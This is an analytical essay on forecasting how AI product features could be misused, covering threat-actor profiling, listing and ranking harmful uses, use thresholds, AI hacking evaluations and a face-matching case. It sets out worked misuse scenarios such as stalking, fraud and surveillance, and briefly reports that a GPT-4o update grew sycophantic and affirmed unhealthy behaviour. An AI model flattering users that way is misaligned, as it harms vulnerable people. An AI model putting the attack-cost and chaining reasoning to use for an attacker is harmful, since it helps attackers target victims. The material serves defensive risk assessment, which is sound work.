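"Little money and no technical skill" is still vague, and companies' own descriptions are often vaguer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The start-up Magic was fairly specific about one attacker it described, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Other companies wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without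 defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Two companies can therefore publish results on what sounds like the same risk but have quite different attackers in mind.

Zhang proposes rating each actor on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, with boundaries that an outsider could check. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and their boundaries are based partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers run from less than a day to more than six months.

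Zhang gives two example profiles. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone and has months to spend but hardly any money. The other is a five-person criminal gang that has money and some AI skill but knows little about its targets and wants to be paid within a week. Both might count as "moderately capable", but evaluators should test different things for each. Because the student already knows the biology, evaluators should test whether a model helps with planning, and for the gang, whether it speeds up research on targets.

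The tiers are hard to assign consistently. Zhang describes the student as having minimal experience beyond basic consumer chatbots, yet puts him in the tier for people who run their own models. Zhang also describes the gang's fluency as "intermediate" but rates it "advanced".

The former partner would rate in the lowest tier for nearly everything except time, and an evaluator who saw only these ratings would probably dismiss him. He is dangerous because he knows the victim and has photos of her dog. Zhang's taxonomy has no row for this because it covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It also has no row for the legal powers that set states apart from criminals. A forecaster who uses the taxonomy for consumer features should add rows for both.

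### Ways of producing the list

A developer working alone might foresee that stalkers could use a feature but overlook dog thieves. Several methods can help produce a fuller list, and they tend to miss different users and uses.

Programmers often describe a product through use cases, such as "the owner uploads a photo and receives sightings". In software security, John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed in 1999 that they also describe *abuse cases*, which are interactions that end in harm to the system or to someone with a stake in it. A team goes through the product's functions and asks who might want each one to harm somebody else. Each abuse case is tied to a part of the design, so engineers can act on it. But the method starts from the product's functions, so it can miss uses that bypass them, such as licensing the underlying model to an army.

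*Consequence scanning* is quicker. Doteveryone, a British think tank, published the method in 2019. A product team holds short, regular meetings during development to list intended and unintended consequences, then decides which to encourage and which to reduce. The team can repeat this with every release, which is useful for products that change often. The drawback is that the participants built the product, and few of them know from experience how spies or burglars work.

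*Threatcasting* looks much further ahead. Brian David Johnson, a former futurist at the chip maker Intel, developed it and later ran a laboratory for it at Arizona State University. Groups of soldiers, engineers and academics write stories about a particular person facing a threat about ten years from now. They then work backwards to identify what would have to happen first and which signs would show that the threat was coming. The method suits uses that need years of adaptation, such as drone navigation from street scans, better than it suits an app that changes every month. A vivid story can also make an unlikely threat seem probable.

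Workshops bring in people who know things the team doesn't. Security practitioners know what their former employers lack, as Nick Waters did when he saw a military use for Niantic's mapping model. Affected people know about methods that experts may think too crude to mention, such as an abuser using a password they already know. These workshops cost more than a team meeting, and a company that asks survivors of abuse to describe what happened needs to treat them with care.

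A language model can list hundreds of possible users and uses of a feature in minutes, at almost no cost. Its training data probably covers more crimes than anyone on the team has read about, but someone still has to decide which entries matter.

Experiments with older methods give some reason to combine methods. In 2016, Forrest Shull and Nancy Mead of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute reported on a comparison of three ways to find threats to a system. Teams that imagined specific villains gave consistent results but found only some kinds of threat. Teams that used a deck of cards prompting them to think about different motives and methods collectively found almost every kind, but the kinds found varied widely from team to team. Threat profiles resemble the imagined villains, so a team that uses only profiles may consistently miss the same kinds of threat.

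Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre (2009) compared misuse cases, which are closely related to abuse cases, with attack trees in two experiments with 28 and 35 participants. Attack trees are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. Participants found more threats with attack trees. They liked the two methods about equally, and how much they liked a method was unrelated to how well they did with it. This is a good reason not to put much weight on studies that mainly report that people found a tool useful.

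### What the studies of newer tools found

Since 2023, researchers have tested several tools that use language models to help people foresee harm. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), which combines ways an AI system might go wrong with people it might affect and turns each combination into a short unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model then fill in the harm. The researchers examined 4,113 harms for five AI products and found that people and the model together gave more varied examples than either alone. In interviews, nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool had shown them harms they would not have thought of. Some also warned that it could make thinking of harms easier but leave people with the demanding job of reviewing them.

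BLIP, by Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues (2024), takes its examples from events instead. It collects articles about undesirable effects of technology, then summarises and sorts them. In two studies with 15 computer science researchers, participants listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or with an ordinary web search. The sample was small, but the comparison is useful because most people would otherwise use web search.

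Farsight, by Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024), is a tool for developers to use while writing instructions for a new AI application. It shows news about related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study with 42 people who build such prototypes, participants were better at finding harms on their own after using it. This suggests that they learned something, though the study could not show whether the effect lasted.

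ExploreGen is a tool that generates possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act. Viviane Herdel and colleagues (2024) tested it on face recognition, which makes their study the closest to the subject here. Across nine small studies, 25 practitioners found the uses realistic, and many of the uses were new to them. They judged about 95 percent of the risk classifications accurate.

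Newer work has better outcome measures. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) built Privy, which guides developers through a privacy assessment of a planned consumer AI product. They randomly assigned 24 practitioners to use either a version with a language model or a plain template. Thirteen independent privacy experts rated both groups' assessments highly, but rated those made with the language model higher. The structure therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, which a team without a special tool could get from a good template. Pooja Rao and colleagues (2025) found that only 14 percent of model cards, the public descriptions that accompany AI models, mention risks. They built RiskRAG, which draws on past incidents to write risk reports, and in a preliminary test 50 developers preferred its reports to ordinary model cards.

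None of these studies followed products after release to see which of the listed uses happened. They measured the length, variety or judged quality of lists, and a long, varied list can still omit the use that turns out to matter. Current language models would write better lists than those in the 2023 and 2024 studies, so the remaining difficulty is probably reviewing the entries.

Some of these tools can also miss harmful uses of a feature that works correctly. AHA! starts from an AI system that behaves badly, for example by making a mistake. But when the former partner uploads a picture of a dog to the lost-pet app, the app finds the dog, just as it was designed to. A developer who uses a language model to list possible uses should therefore ask it who would benefit if the feature worked exactly as advertised. It also makes sense for the team to write its own list first, because people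 who have just read 200 suggestions may find it hard to think of anything else.

### Ranking by marginal usefulness

A team can't investigate 200 uses, so it has to rank them. It can start by comparing each use with the actor's best alternative on speed, scale, cost and skill. Speed matters most when information goes out of date. Scale matters when one person could repeat the act against thousands of victims. Lower cost and skill requirements let more people try. The table makes this comparison for the lost-pet app. The app is invented, and the entries are judgements.

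| Actor and aim | Best alternative | Speed | Scale | Cost | Skill | Marginal usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner tracing someone | Friends, an investigator | Days, not weeks | One victim | Saves an investigator's fee | None needed | High |
| Small police force tracing a suspect | Asking residents for footage | Hours, not days | A few cases | Saves staff time | Little needed either way | Medium |
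| Thief tracking a valuable dog | Watching parks and social media | Somewhat faster | Several dogs | Saves little | None needed either way | Medium |
| State agency with its own cameras | Face and number-plate search | No faster | Already national | Saves nothing | Already trained | Low |

How good the app must be before any of these people would bother with it depends on test results. The ranking also needs an estimate of harm, for which a rough formula is

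extra harm = (attempts with the feature × success rate with it − attempts without it × success rate without it) × harm per success.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to trace a former partner who has a dog, and 20 percent succeed, which makes 200 victims. With the app, 1,200 people try because it is easier, and 25 percent succeed, which makes 300. Of the 100 extra victims, 50 come from the higher success rate among the original 1,000, and 50 come from the 200 people who would not have tried without the app. Developers can easily forget this second group because they tend to imagine a determined attacker who would have tried anyway.

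Suppose the state agency runs 50 searches a year and the app raises its success rate from 90 to 92 percent, so it finds one more person a year. For this use to rank above stalking, that one case would have to be at least 100 times as harmful as a stalking case. This is possible if the agency hunts dissidents to kill them. The numbers are made up, but writing them down shows which guess the ranking depends on.

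A developer can sometimes measure how much a feature adds to what people can already do. In an *uplift trial*, one group attempts a task with the AI system and another attempts it with the best alternative. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only ordinary internet search. This is a large effect, but it does not show how much a trained biologist would gain or whether the novices could carry out laboratory work. For the lost-pet app, a company could ask some employees to locate consenting colleagues' dogs with the app and others to try without it.

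Methods for such trials are still developing. In November 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

### Do lists overlook surveillance and targeting?

Some researchers think the usual lists focus on the wrong uses. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their view, this has hidden how armies already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets. They point to Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, systems that relied on personal data and that the Israeli military used to help select targets in Gaza.

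Policymakers who worry about future weapons tend to propose limits on computing power or the release of models. The paper argues that such limits do nothing about the personal data that companies collect from the web or buy, then use to train commercial models. An adversary might extract this data from a model or use the model to draw conclusions about particular groups of people. The paper recommends that policymakers consider removing personal data from training sets and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

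They are largely right about where attention goes. According to Zhang, nearly all AI developers' published safety policies set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on surveillance. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, still centres on these weapons and on cyberattacks.

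Khlaaf and her co-authors show that policymakers discuss weapons a great deal and surveillance very little, but they do not show that the focus on weapons causes the neglect of surveillance. Commercial interest is at least as plausible an explanation, because governments pay for surveillance and targeting tools, and a company that sells to them has little reason to list its customers as misusers. Khlaaf and her co-authors leave open whether surveillance was left out deliberately.

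Their examples also only partly support the claim about commercial models. They acknowledge that the three Israeli systems are not foundation models. They also cite a demonstration in which people connected smart glasses to a commercial face search service, then used a language model to work out a stranger's name and job. The face search did the part that would have been hardest by hand. The demonstration is good evidence that lists limited to large models will miss important uses, but weaker evidence that personal data inside the language model was the problem. States usually have better records on their own residents than a chatbot does, so such data probably adds the most for foreign governments and private individuals.

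The usual reply is that the few skilled evaluators should focus on the most severe harms, such as a pandemic that could kill millions of people. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed ten million people by only one in 100,000, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. This reasoning supports the focus of reports like GovAI's, and it has become stronger since 2024, when Khlaaf and her co-authors called the weapons risk hypothetical. The 2026 uplift trial found a large gain for novices, at least on knowledge tasks. Zhang also reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

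But a list can put severe harms first and still include surveillance. Choosing targets in a war can also kill thousands of people, and armed forces have already used AI to choose targets in Gaza. The reply also depends on the same people being able to do either job, but a virologist who tests chatbots probably has little expertise to offer a team that builds doorbell cameras, and that team would not be studying viruses anyway. If the team's list covered only weapons of mass destruction, it would be empty, and the team might wrongly conclude that its product had no security uses.

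Limited resources also constrain listing much less than testing. An uplift trial in biology needs rare experts, many participants and a lot of money, while a first list of surveillance uses for a photo app takes a few people an afternoon. A company that makes both a general assistant and a photo app could reasonably spend most of its testing budget finding out whether the assistant helps with weapons, and still write threat profiles for the photo app.

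## Reading ordinary evaluations for early signs

A threat profile describes who might want a feature and for what task, but not whether the feature is already good enough for them to use. The company usually has much of the evidence on this, because product teams constantly test whether customers will be happy. A *use threshold* is the level of accuracy, cost or speed at which a capability becomes worth using for a given security purpose. An *evaluation scan* is a regular review of product teams' ordinary test results to find which use thresholds a feature has crossed or soon will.

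### How to do a scan

Suppose a company sells software that transcribes business meetings. The reviewer begins by collecting the tests the team already runs. These probably measure speed, cost and the word error rate, which is the share of words the software gets wrong.

The reviewer then names the security task that each test resembles. Transcribing a meeting is a lot like transcribing an intercepted phone call, which an intelligence service might do to find calls that mention a certain person. Most of these tasks will come from the threat profiles, but a test can also suggest one that nobody had listed.

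Translating the team's metric into the one the other user cares about takes the most thought. The company knows that its software gets 8 percent of words wrong. The intelligence service needs to know how many of the relevant calls the software will find and how many others it will flag by mistake, and errors in most words don't matter to it. Suppose that 100 out of a million calls mention the name, and that the software finds 80 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the rest. The analysts get about 1,080 calls, 93 percent of them flagged by mistake. Consumers wouldn't accept a product that was wrong so often. But at five minutes per call, the analysts can listen to all the flagged calls in 90 hours, whereas the full million would take about 83,000.

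The reviewer can't calculate these figures from the word error rate, because software often makes more mistakes on names than on common words, and phone audio is worse than meeting-room audio. Measuring them may require an extra test, such as running the software on a few hundred phone recordings that contain names.

The reviewer next estimates the use threshold, which depends on what the service has now. If its current software finds 50 percent of the relevant calls, the new software becomes interesting to the service when it finds somewhere above 50 percent with the same rate of false alarms. The reviewer records how far the latest result is from the threshold and how fast results have been changing, then sets a date for the next review or an event that will trigger it, such as a new model or a price cut.

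The results go into a register with one row for each combination of feature and security task. The products and numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature and its ordinary test | Security task | What that user counts | Use threshold | Latest result and trend | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcription: 8% of words wrong | Intelligence service searching calls for a name | Relevant calls found, at one false alarm per 1,000 | 50% | 80%; crossed last year | Now, to decide what to do |
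| Lost-pet finder: a true sighting in the top ten for 70% of dogs | Former partner tracing someone | Searches that lead to the right street | 10% | 4%, doubling every six months as customers join | In three months, or at launch in a new country |
| Family-history app: customers keep 60% of its biographies unedited | Fraudster researching strangers | Correct profiles of living people | 28% | 20%, up from 12% a year ago | In six months, or when the app adds new records |
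| Travel app that guesses where a photo was taken: right country for 90% | Army locating a unit from a soldier's snapshot | Photos placed within 100 metres | 5% | 1%, flat for two years | In a year, or when the team adds street-level images |

The travel app names the right country for nine photos in ten, but the number it locates closely enough for the army's purposes is only a fifth of what the army would need, and that number isn't rising. The lost-pet finder would cross its threshold in about eight months even if nobody improved the software, because new customers' cameras are covering more streets. A team that tracked only the quality of its matching would miss this growth in coverage.

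### What a completed task costs

The fraudster's threshold of 28 percent comes from a comparison of costs. Say the family-history app charges $0.40 for each biography, and the fraudster pays a helper $1 to check it against some public pages. If one biography in five is correct, he needs five attempts on average to get a good one, which costs him 5 × $1.40 = $7. In general,

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

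At 80 percent success, the cost falls to $1.75. Suppose he could instead hire someone to do the research by hand for $5. The app costs more than this worker at 20 percent success and much less at 80 percent. They cost the same when $1.40 ÷ success rate = $5, at a success rate of 28 percent. The app would still be wrong nearly three times out of four at that point, and a product team would hardly consider it a finished feature.

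*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to language models and compares the result with the cost of hiring an expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on one set of competition maths problems and every 7.1 months on another. A forecaster who watches only accuracy would miss this decline, even though a price cut alone can make a new use practical.

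Their formula leaves out the cost of checking results, which is almost zero on test problems with known answers. Real users have to find out which results are right, and that doesn't necessarily get cheaper when AI does. At a 20 percent success rate, even if the app were free, the fraudster would spend $5 on checking for each correct profile, as much as the human worker charges. But some tasks need no checking because success is obvious, as when a stolen password opens an account. With free checking, the break-even success rate in the example drops from 28 percent to 8 percent, so reviewers should expect early use for such tasks.

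The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures. But the app might succeed every time with a fifth of all people and never with the rest. A fraudster who doesn't care whom he robs can move on to the next stranger and still pays $7 for each correct profile, but a stalker who wants to know about one particular person might try a hundred times and get nothing.

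Users can often raise the success rate by spending more on each attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular let AI models work much longer than usual on hacking tasks. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. A register entry should therefore include both the score and the budget, because an attacker may be willing to spend far more per attempt than a product team does.

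Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure tends to fall at first as the spending limit rises, then goes up again when the extra money mostly prolongs runs that are already hopeless. The reviewer should use the lowest figure, because a sensible attacker would choose the limit that produces it.

### Why thresholds differ between users

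The fraudster can throw away a wrong profile and lose only $1.40. Other users pay more for failure. Suppose that each failed attempt costs the user another $100, perhaps because it alerts the victim. The cost per completed task is then

($1.40 + $100 × failure rate) ÷ success rate,

and the break-even success rate rises from 28 percent to about 97 percent. The same software, at the same price, could be a bargain for one criminal and useless to another.

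Reliability also matters more when the user gets fewer chances. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on realistic simulated networks and found that they could complete a fair share of the attack tasks, but their results varied when researchers repeated the runs. The systems also set off decoys meant to catch intruders. A gang with thousands of possible targets can tolerate these failures, but a spy who has to stay hidden in one network probably can't.

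An army that acts on a false match may kill someone who has nothing to do with the war. It should demand extremely high accuracy or insist on other evidence, but its behaviour depends on how much it actually cares about such errors, and the people who die from them usually don't choose the software. An army that cares little about strangers' lives may start using a tool at an accuracy its developer would find absurd. If developers predict adoption by asking how accurate a tool ought to be before anyone relies on it, they will set the threshold too high, and someone will use the tool earlier than they expect.

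The alternative also depends on the actor. Only someone who has money and can trust a helper with a crime can hire the $5 worker. A stalker who works alone can't, so his threshold depends on how much time and money the result is worth to him. Zhang's ratings of an actor's money, skill and time indicate which alternatives the actor has.

### Trends, jumps and saturated tests

Drawing a trend line through several results in the same row of a register can give a badly wrong date for when the threshold will be crossed, as hacking tests show. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every 8 months, which it revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude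 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could do tasks of about 16 minutes in AISI's test. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about five doublings. At 8 months per doubling, models would have reached eight-hour tasks in a little over three years, and at 4.7 months in about two years. Mythos Preview, released about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are not many, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. Still, a reviewer who had used either trend to schedule the next review would have scheduled it more than a year too late.

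AISI also found a jump between two versions of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had finished before. A trigger such as "when the company releases a new model" would have missed this, so triggers should also cover updates to existing models.

Sudden jumps happen partly because many security tasks are chains in which every step has to work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, as a 32-step attack on a company that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of successive models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16, but neither ever reached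 the end. In April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs by OpenAI's count or three by AISI's. The later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

Steady improvement can produce this pattern. If each of 32 steps independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 3 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds 52 percent of the time. Anyone who recorded only finished attacks would have seen repeated failures and then a sudden success, even though the number of completed steps had been rising for months. A scan should therefore record partial progress wherever a team's tests allow it.

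A test can also become *saturated*, meaning too easy to show progress. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, rose from about 20 percent for models of early 2025 to about 93 percent, so Anterola and colleagues exclude it from their method. AISI keeps its own tests usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

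Consumer tests probably saturate even sooner, because a team has little reason to write harder ones once customers stop complaining. If the transcription software gets 99 percent of words right in quiet rooms, that score can stay flat for years while the software gets much better at transcribing calls on noisy phone lines. The reviewer needs a harder test to see that improvement.

Better tools can sharply improve a model's performance even when the model itself doesn't change. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from 2024. In a test on one kind of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

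These are reasons to review often and use several triggers, rather than rely on a single date taken from a trend line. Competing products can also affect how soon a review is needed. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. A company that restricts a feature should review that decision within months, because the people it shut out may by then be able to get the same capability elsewhere.

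### Features that each look harmless alone

Teams can also underestimate the risk from a chain when each owns a different step. Suppose a fraud has three steps and a fraudster succeeds at each 30 percent of the time. His overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. A company then releases three features, each of which raises one step to 60 percent. Each team tests only its own feature and reports that it doubles a small risk, from 2.7 to 5.4 percent. With all three features, his chance is 21.6 percent, eight times what it was.

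Combining features can also save work. A person who uses three separate apps has to copy results from one to the next, while an assistant that contains all three can do this itself. The smart-glasses demonstration that Khlaaf and her co-authors cite was powerful because it combined features in this way.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar problem for single models. A model that is partly competent at several parts of a dangerous task may pick up the rest from instructions and examples in the conversation. Evaluators who test each part separately can find that the model narrowly fails all of them and wrongly conclude that it is far from capable of the whole task.

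Testing every combination is impractical, because even 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The threat profiles make the problem manageable because each one already lists the tasks in a chain, so the reviewer can write next to each task which of the company's features help with it. Wherever two or more features appear in the same chain, someone should try the whole chain with all of them switched on. The reviewer should also list other companies' products, since the user can combine those too.

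### Linking test scores to real attacks

Most research on how test scores relate to actual harm is about cyberattacks, for which there are many tests and a long record of incidents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists tests ranging from multiple-choice questions on security to simulated bug bounties, in which companies pay for reports of software flaws.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) start with attacks and then look for tests, the reverse of an evaluation scan. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. For each kind, they used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time,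 money or skill. They argue that the main danger of AI is a sharp drop in what these stages require, since speeding up a step that was already easy changes little.

They then picked 50 hacking challenges that test the bottlenecks and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. It solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 of medium difficulty, and one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection (40 percent) and lowest at exploiting software flaws (6 percent). Existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws, the skill at which the model was least useful to an attacker. Later results on The Last Ones show that these scores are out of date, but a company's tests can still concentrate on the wrong step.

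The framework lists good measures of cost, such as the time saved compared with a human and the skill a user still needs. But its published results are mostly success rates, which don't show how much money an attacker would save.

The research organisation SaferAI tried to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated how likely a criminal gang would be to produce and deploy working malware if it had an AI model that could solve puzzles up to that level. The starting point was 25 percent without AI. The estimates rose to 30–35 percent for the models of the time, and to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve nearly every puzzle in the test.

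These figures rest on the answers of five experts, who disagreed about what the puzzles meant. One group thought that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messy and that solving isolated puzzles shows little about it. An uplift trial might settle this disagreement, but more accurate scores would not.

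By the end of 2025, SaferAI had extended the method to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each risk model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that all the steps succeed, and the damage per success. Experts estimate how each of these factors changes with an AI model's score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws. The AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing.

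Human experts made the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because the work takes them weeks or months. Language models simulating experts made the rest. In the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase in harm than the models did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes four checks on the simulated experts, such as whether their estimates of the help attackers get rise with the difficulty of the puzzles. None compares the estimates with real attacks. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

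Anterola and colleagues use much the same formula as the estimate of extra harm from the lost-pet app. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they calculate that a company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would give them to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would cause roughly $67 billion in extra harm a year. They chose the values that connect the model's score to this estimate themselves, and they call them illustrative.

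Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards applies once a model finishes The Last Ones at all, regardless of the sum, with the token budget and number of runs fixed in advance. They add a statistical rule meant to prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but it doesn't work, because it tests only whether the true success rate could be zero, and a single success always rules that out. A company that copies the idea should set a minimum rate above zero or accept that one success is enough.

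Someone reviewing a photo app or a transcription tool has far less information than these researchers had, and even they could not find suitable tests for some steps, such as tricking people. Their numbers are not reliable enough to reuse. Their approach is still useful, particularly finding the step that takes an attacker the most effort and checking whether any existing test covers it.

### Can evaluators find the uses first?

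Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding harmful uses. They think current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important ones. Attackers may have stronger motives, and some have a state's budget. A stalker may think for months about how to use a photo app, much longer than the afternoon its maker might spend on the same question.

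Evaluators have some advantages over attackers because they can work on a model before release, use a version without safety training, or train it further for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this is probably enough to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and that much of the advantage disappears if attackers can download or steal the model. With a consumer feature, outsiders get access to the product itself on the day it launches.

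A model that succeeds in a test has shown it has a capability, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on how bad things can get. Its example comes from ordinary product testing. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations did not detect that an update had made GPT-4o so eager to agree with people that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users.

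Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that weaker warning signs will reliably appear before a dangerous capability does. Both might appear at the same time, or so close together that the next review comes too late. The jump on AISI's eight-hour tasks makes this worry more credible than it was when they wrote.

These are strong objections to using an evaluation scan as proof that a feature is safe, but they matter much less if the scan is only meant to direct attention. A false alarm takes up a few hours of a reviewer's time, and a missed use leaves the company about where it would have been without a scan. Every use the scan catches is a gain, even if attackers know of ten others. Barnett and Thiergart accept this limited role themselves, writing that evaluations can give early warning of possible misuse and provide shared evidence for decisions. Sean Peters takes a similar view of trend lines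 for hacking ability in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), writing that their point "isn't to produce definitive risk verdicts" but to let policymakers ask concrete questions, such as what it would take for a model to sustain an attack for an hour.

This reply holds only if nobody treats a register with no crossed thresholds as permission to launch. A manager with a deadline may see four rows below their thresholds and conclude that someone has checked the product for misuse. The company would then be worse off than with no scan, because people would stop looking. To make this less likely, the reviewer should add a row marked "not measured" for every task in the threat profiles that no existing test resembles. It also helps to have someone from outside the team spend a day trying to achieve the actor's goal with the product, without being told which tests it has passed.

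## Worked case: face matching

Face matching is a good first test of the method because much of its history is public. NIST has tested the software for more than twenty years, companies have sold it to parents and police forces, and an army has reportedly used a family photo app to look for wanted people.

### From a photo to a match

A face-matching program first finds and straightens the face in a picture. A neural network then turns the face into a *template*, a list of numbers that is similar for two photos of the same person and different for two strangers. To compare two faces, the program calculates a similarity score from their templates and reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, notes that the system's owner chooses the cut-off as a matter of policy. Raising it reduces the number of wrong matches but causes the program to miss more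 real ones.

*Verification* compares one face with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. *Identification* compares one face with everybody in a database, so each extra person in the database is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return a match. If N people are in the database and the program wrongly matches two strangers at a certain rate, then

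false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N,

which is close to N × the false match rate when that product is small.

Grother describes a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a cut-off that lets through one wrong match per million comparisons. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so on a day with 10,000 visitors the casino will flag about five honest people. Apple claims roughly the same rate for unlocking a phone by face, but phone owners hardly ever notice the errors because the phone makes only one comparison. In a database of 12 million people, the same cut-off would return a wrong match in practically every search. Operators of large systems therefore usually raise the cut-off and accept more misses, although some algorithms keep the rate of wrong matches per search roughly constant as the database grows.

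Police investigators often don't set a cut-off. They ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces and look through them. This finds more suspects, but if the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. People are also bad at comparing strangers' faces. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested two innocent men, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, after face searches pointed to them.

### What NIST's tests found

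NIST runs developers' software on millions of photos that the developers have never seen. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports an exact repeat of a 2013 test and a much larger new one. All the photos in these results are police mugshots, and each figure is for one of the best programs of its year.

| Year and size of database | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed at a 0.1% false positive identification rate |
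|---|---|---|
| 2013, 1.6 million people | 4.1% (NEC) | 9.7% (NEC) |
| 2018, 1.6 million people | 0.23% (Microsoft) | 1.6% (Yitu) |
| 2018, 12 million people | 0.45% (Microsoft) | 10.7% (SIAT) |

Between 2010 and 2013 most developers cut their errors by only about 10 percent. They then replaced older methods with deep neural networks, and by 2018 at least 28 developers had beaten the best program of 2013.

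The 10.7 percent is higher than the 1.6 percent partly because a larger database contains more lookalikes. But the police had also recorded some people under two names, so the test treated two pictures of the same person as pictures of strangers. It counted a correct match between them as a false positive, which raised the cut-off for everyone else. NIST (2021) also removed some pictures that did not belong in the test, including faces on T-shirts and in tattoos. Every program's miss rate fell, so some of the later improvement comes from a cleaner test.

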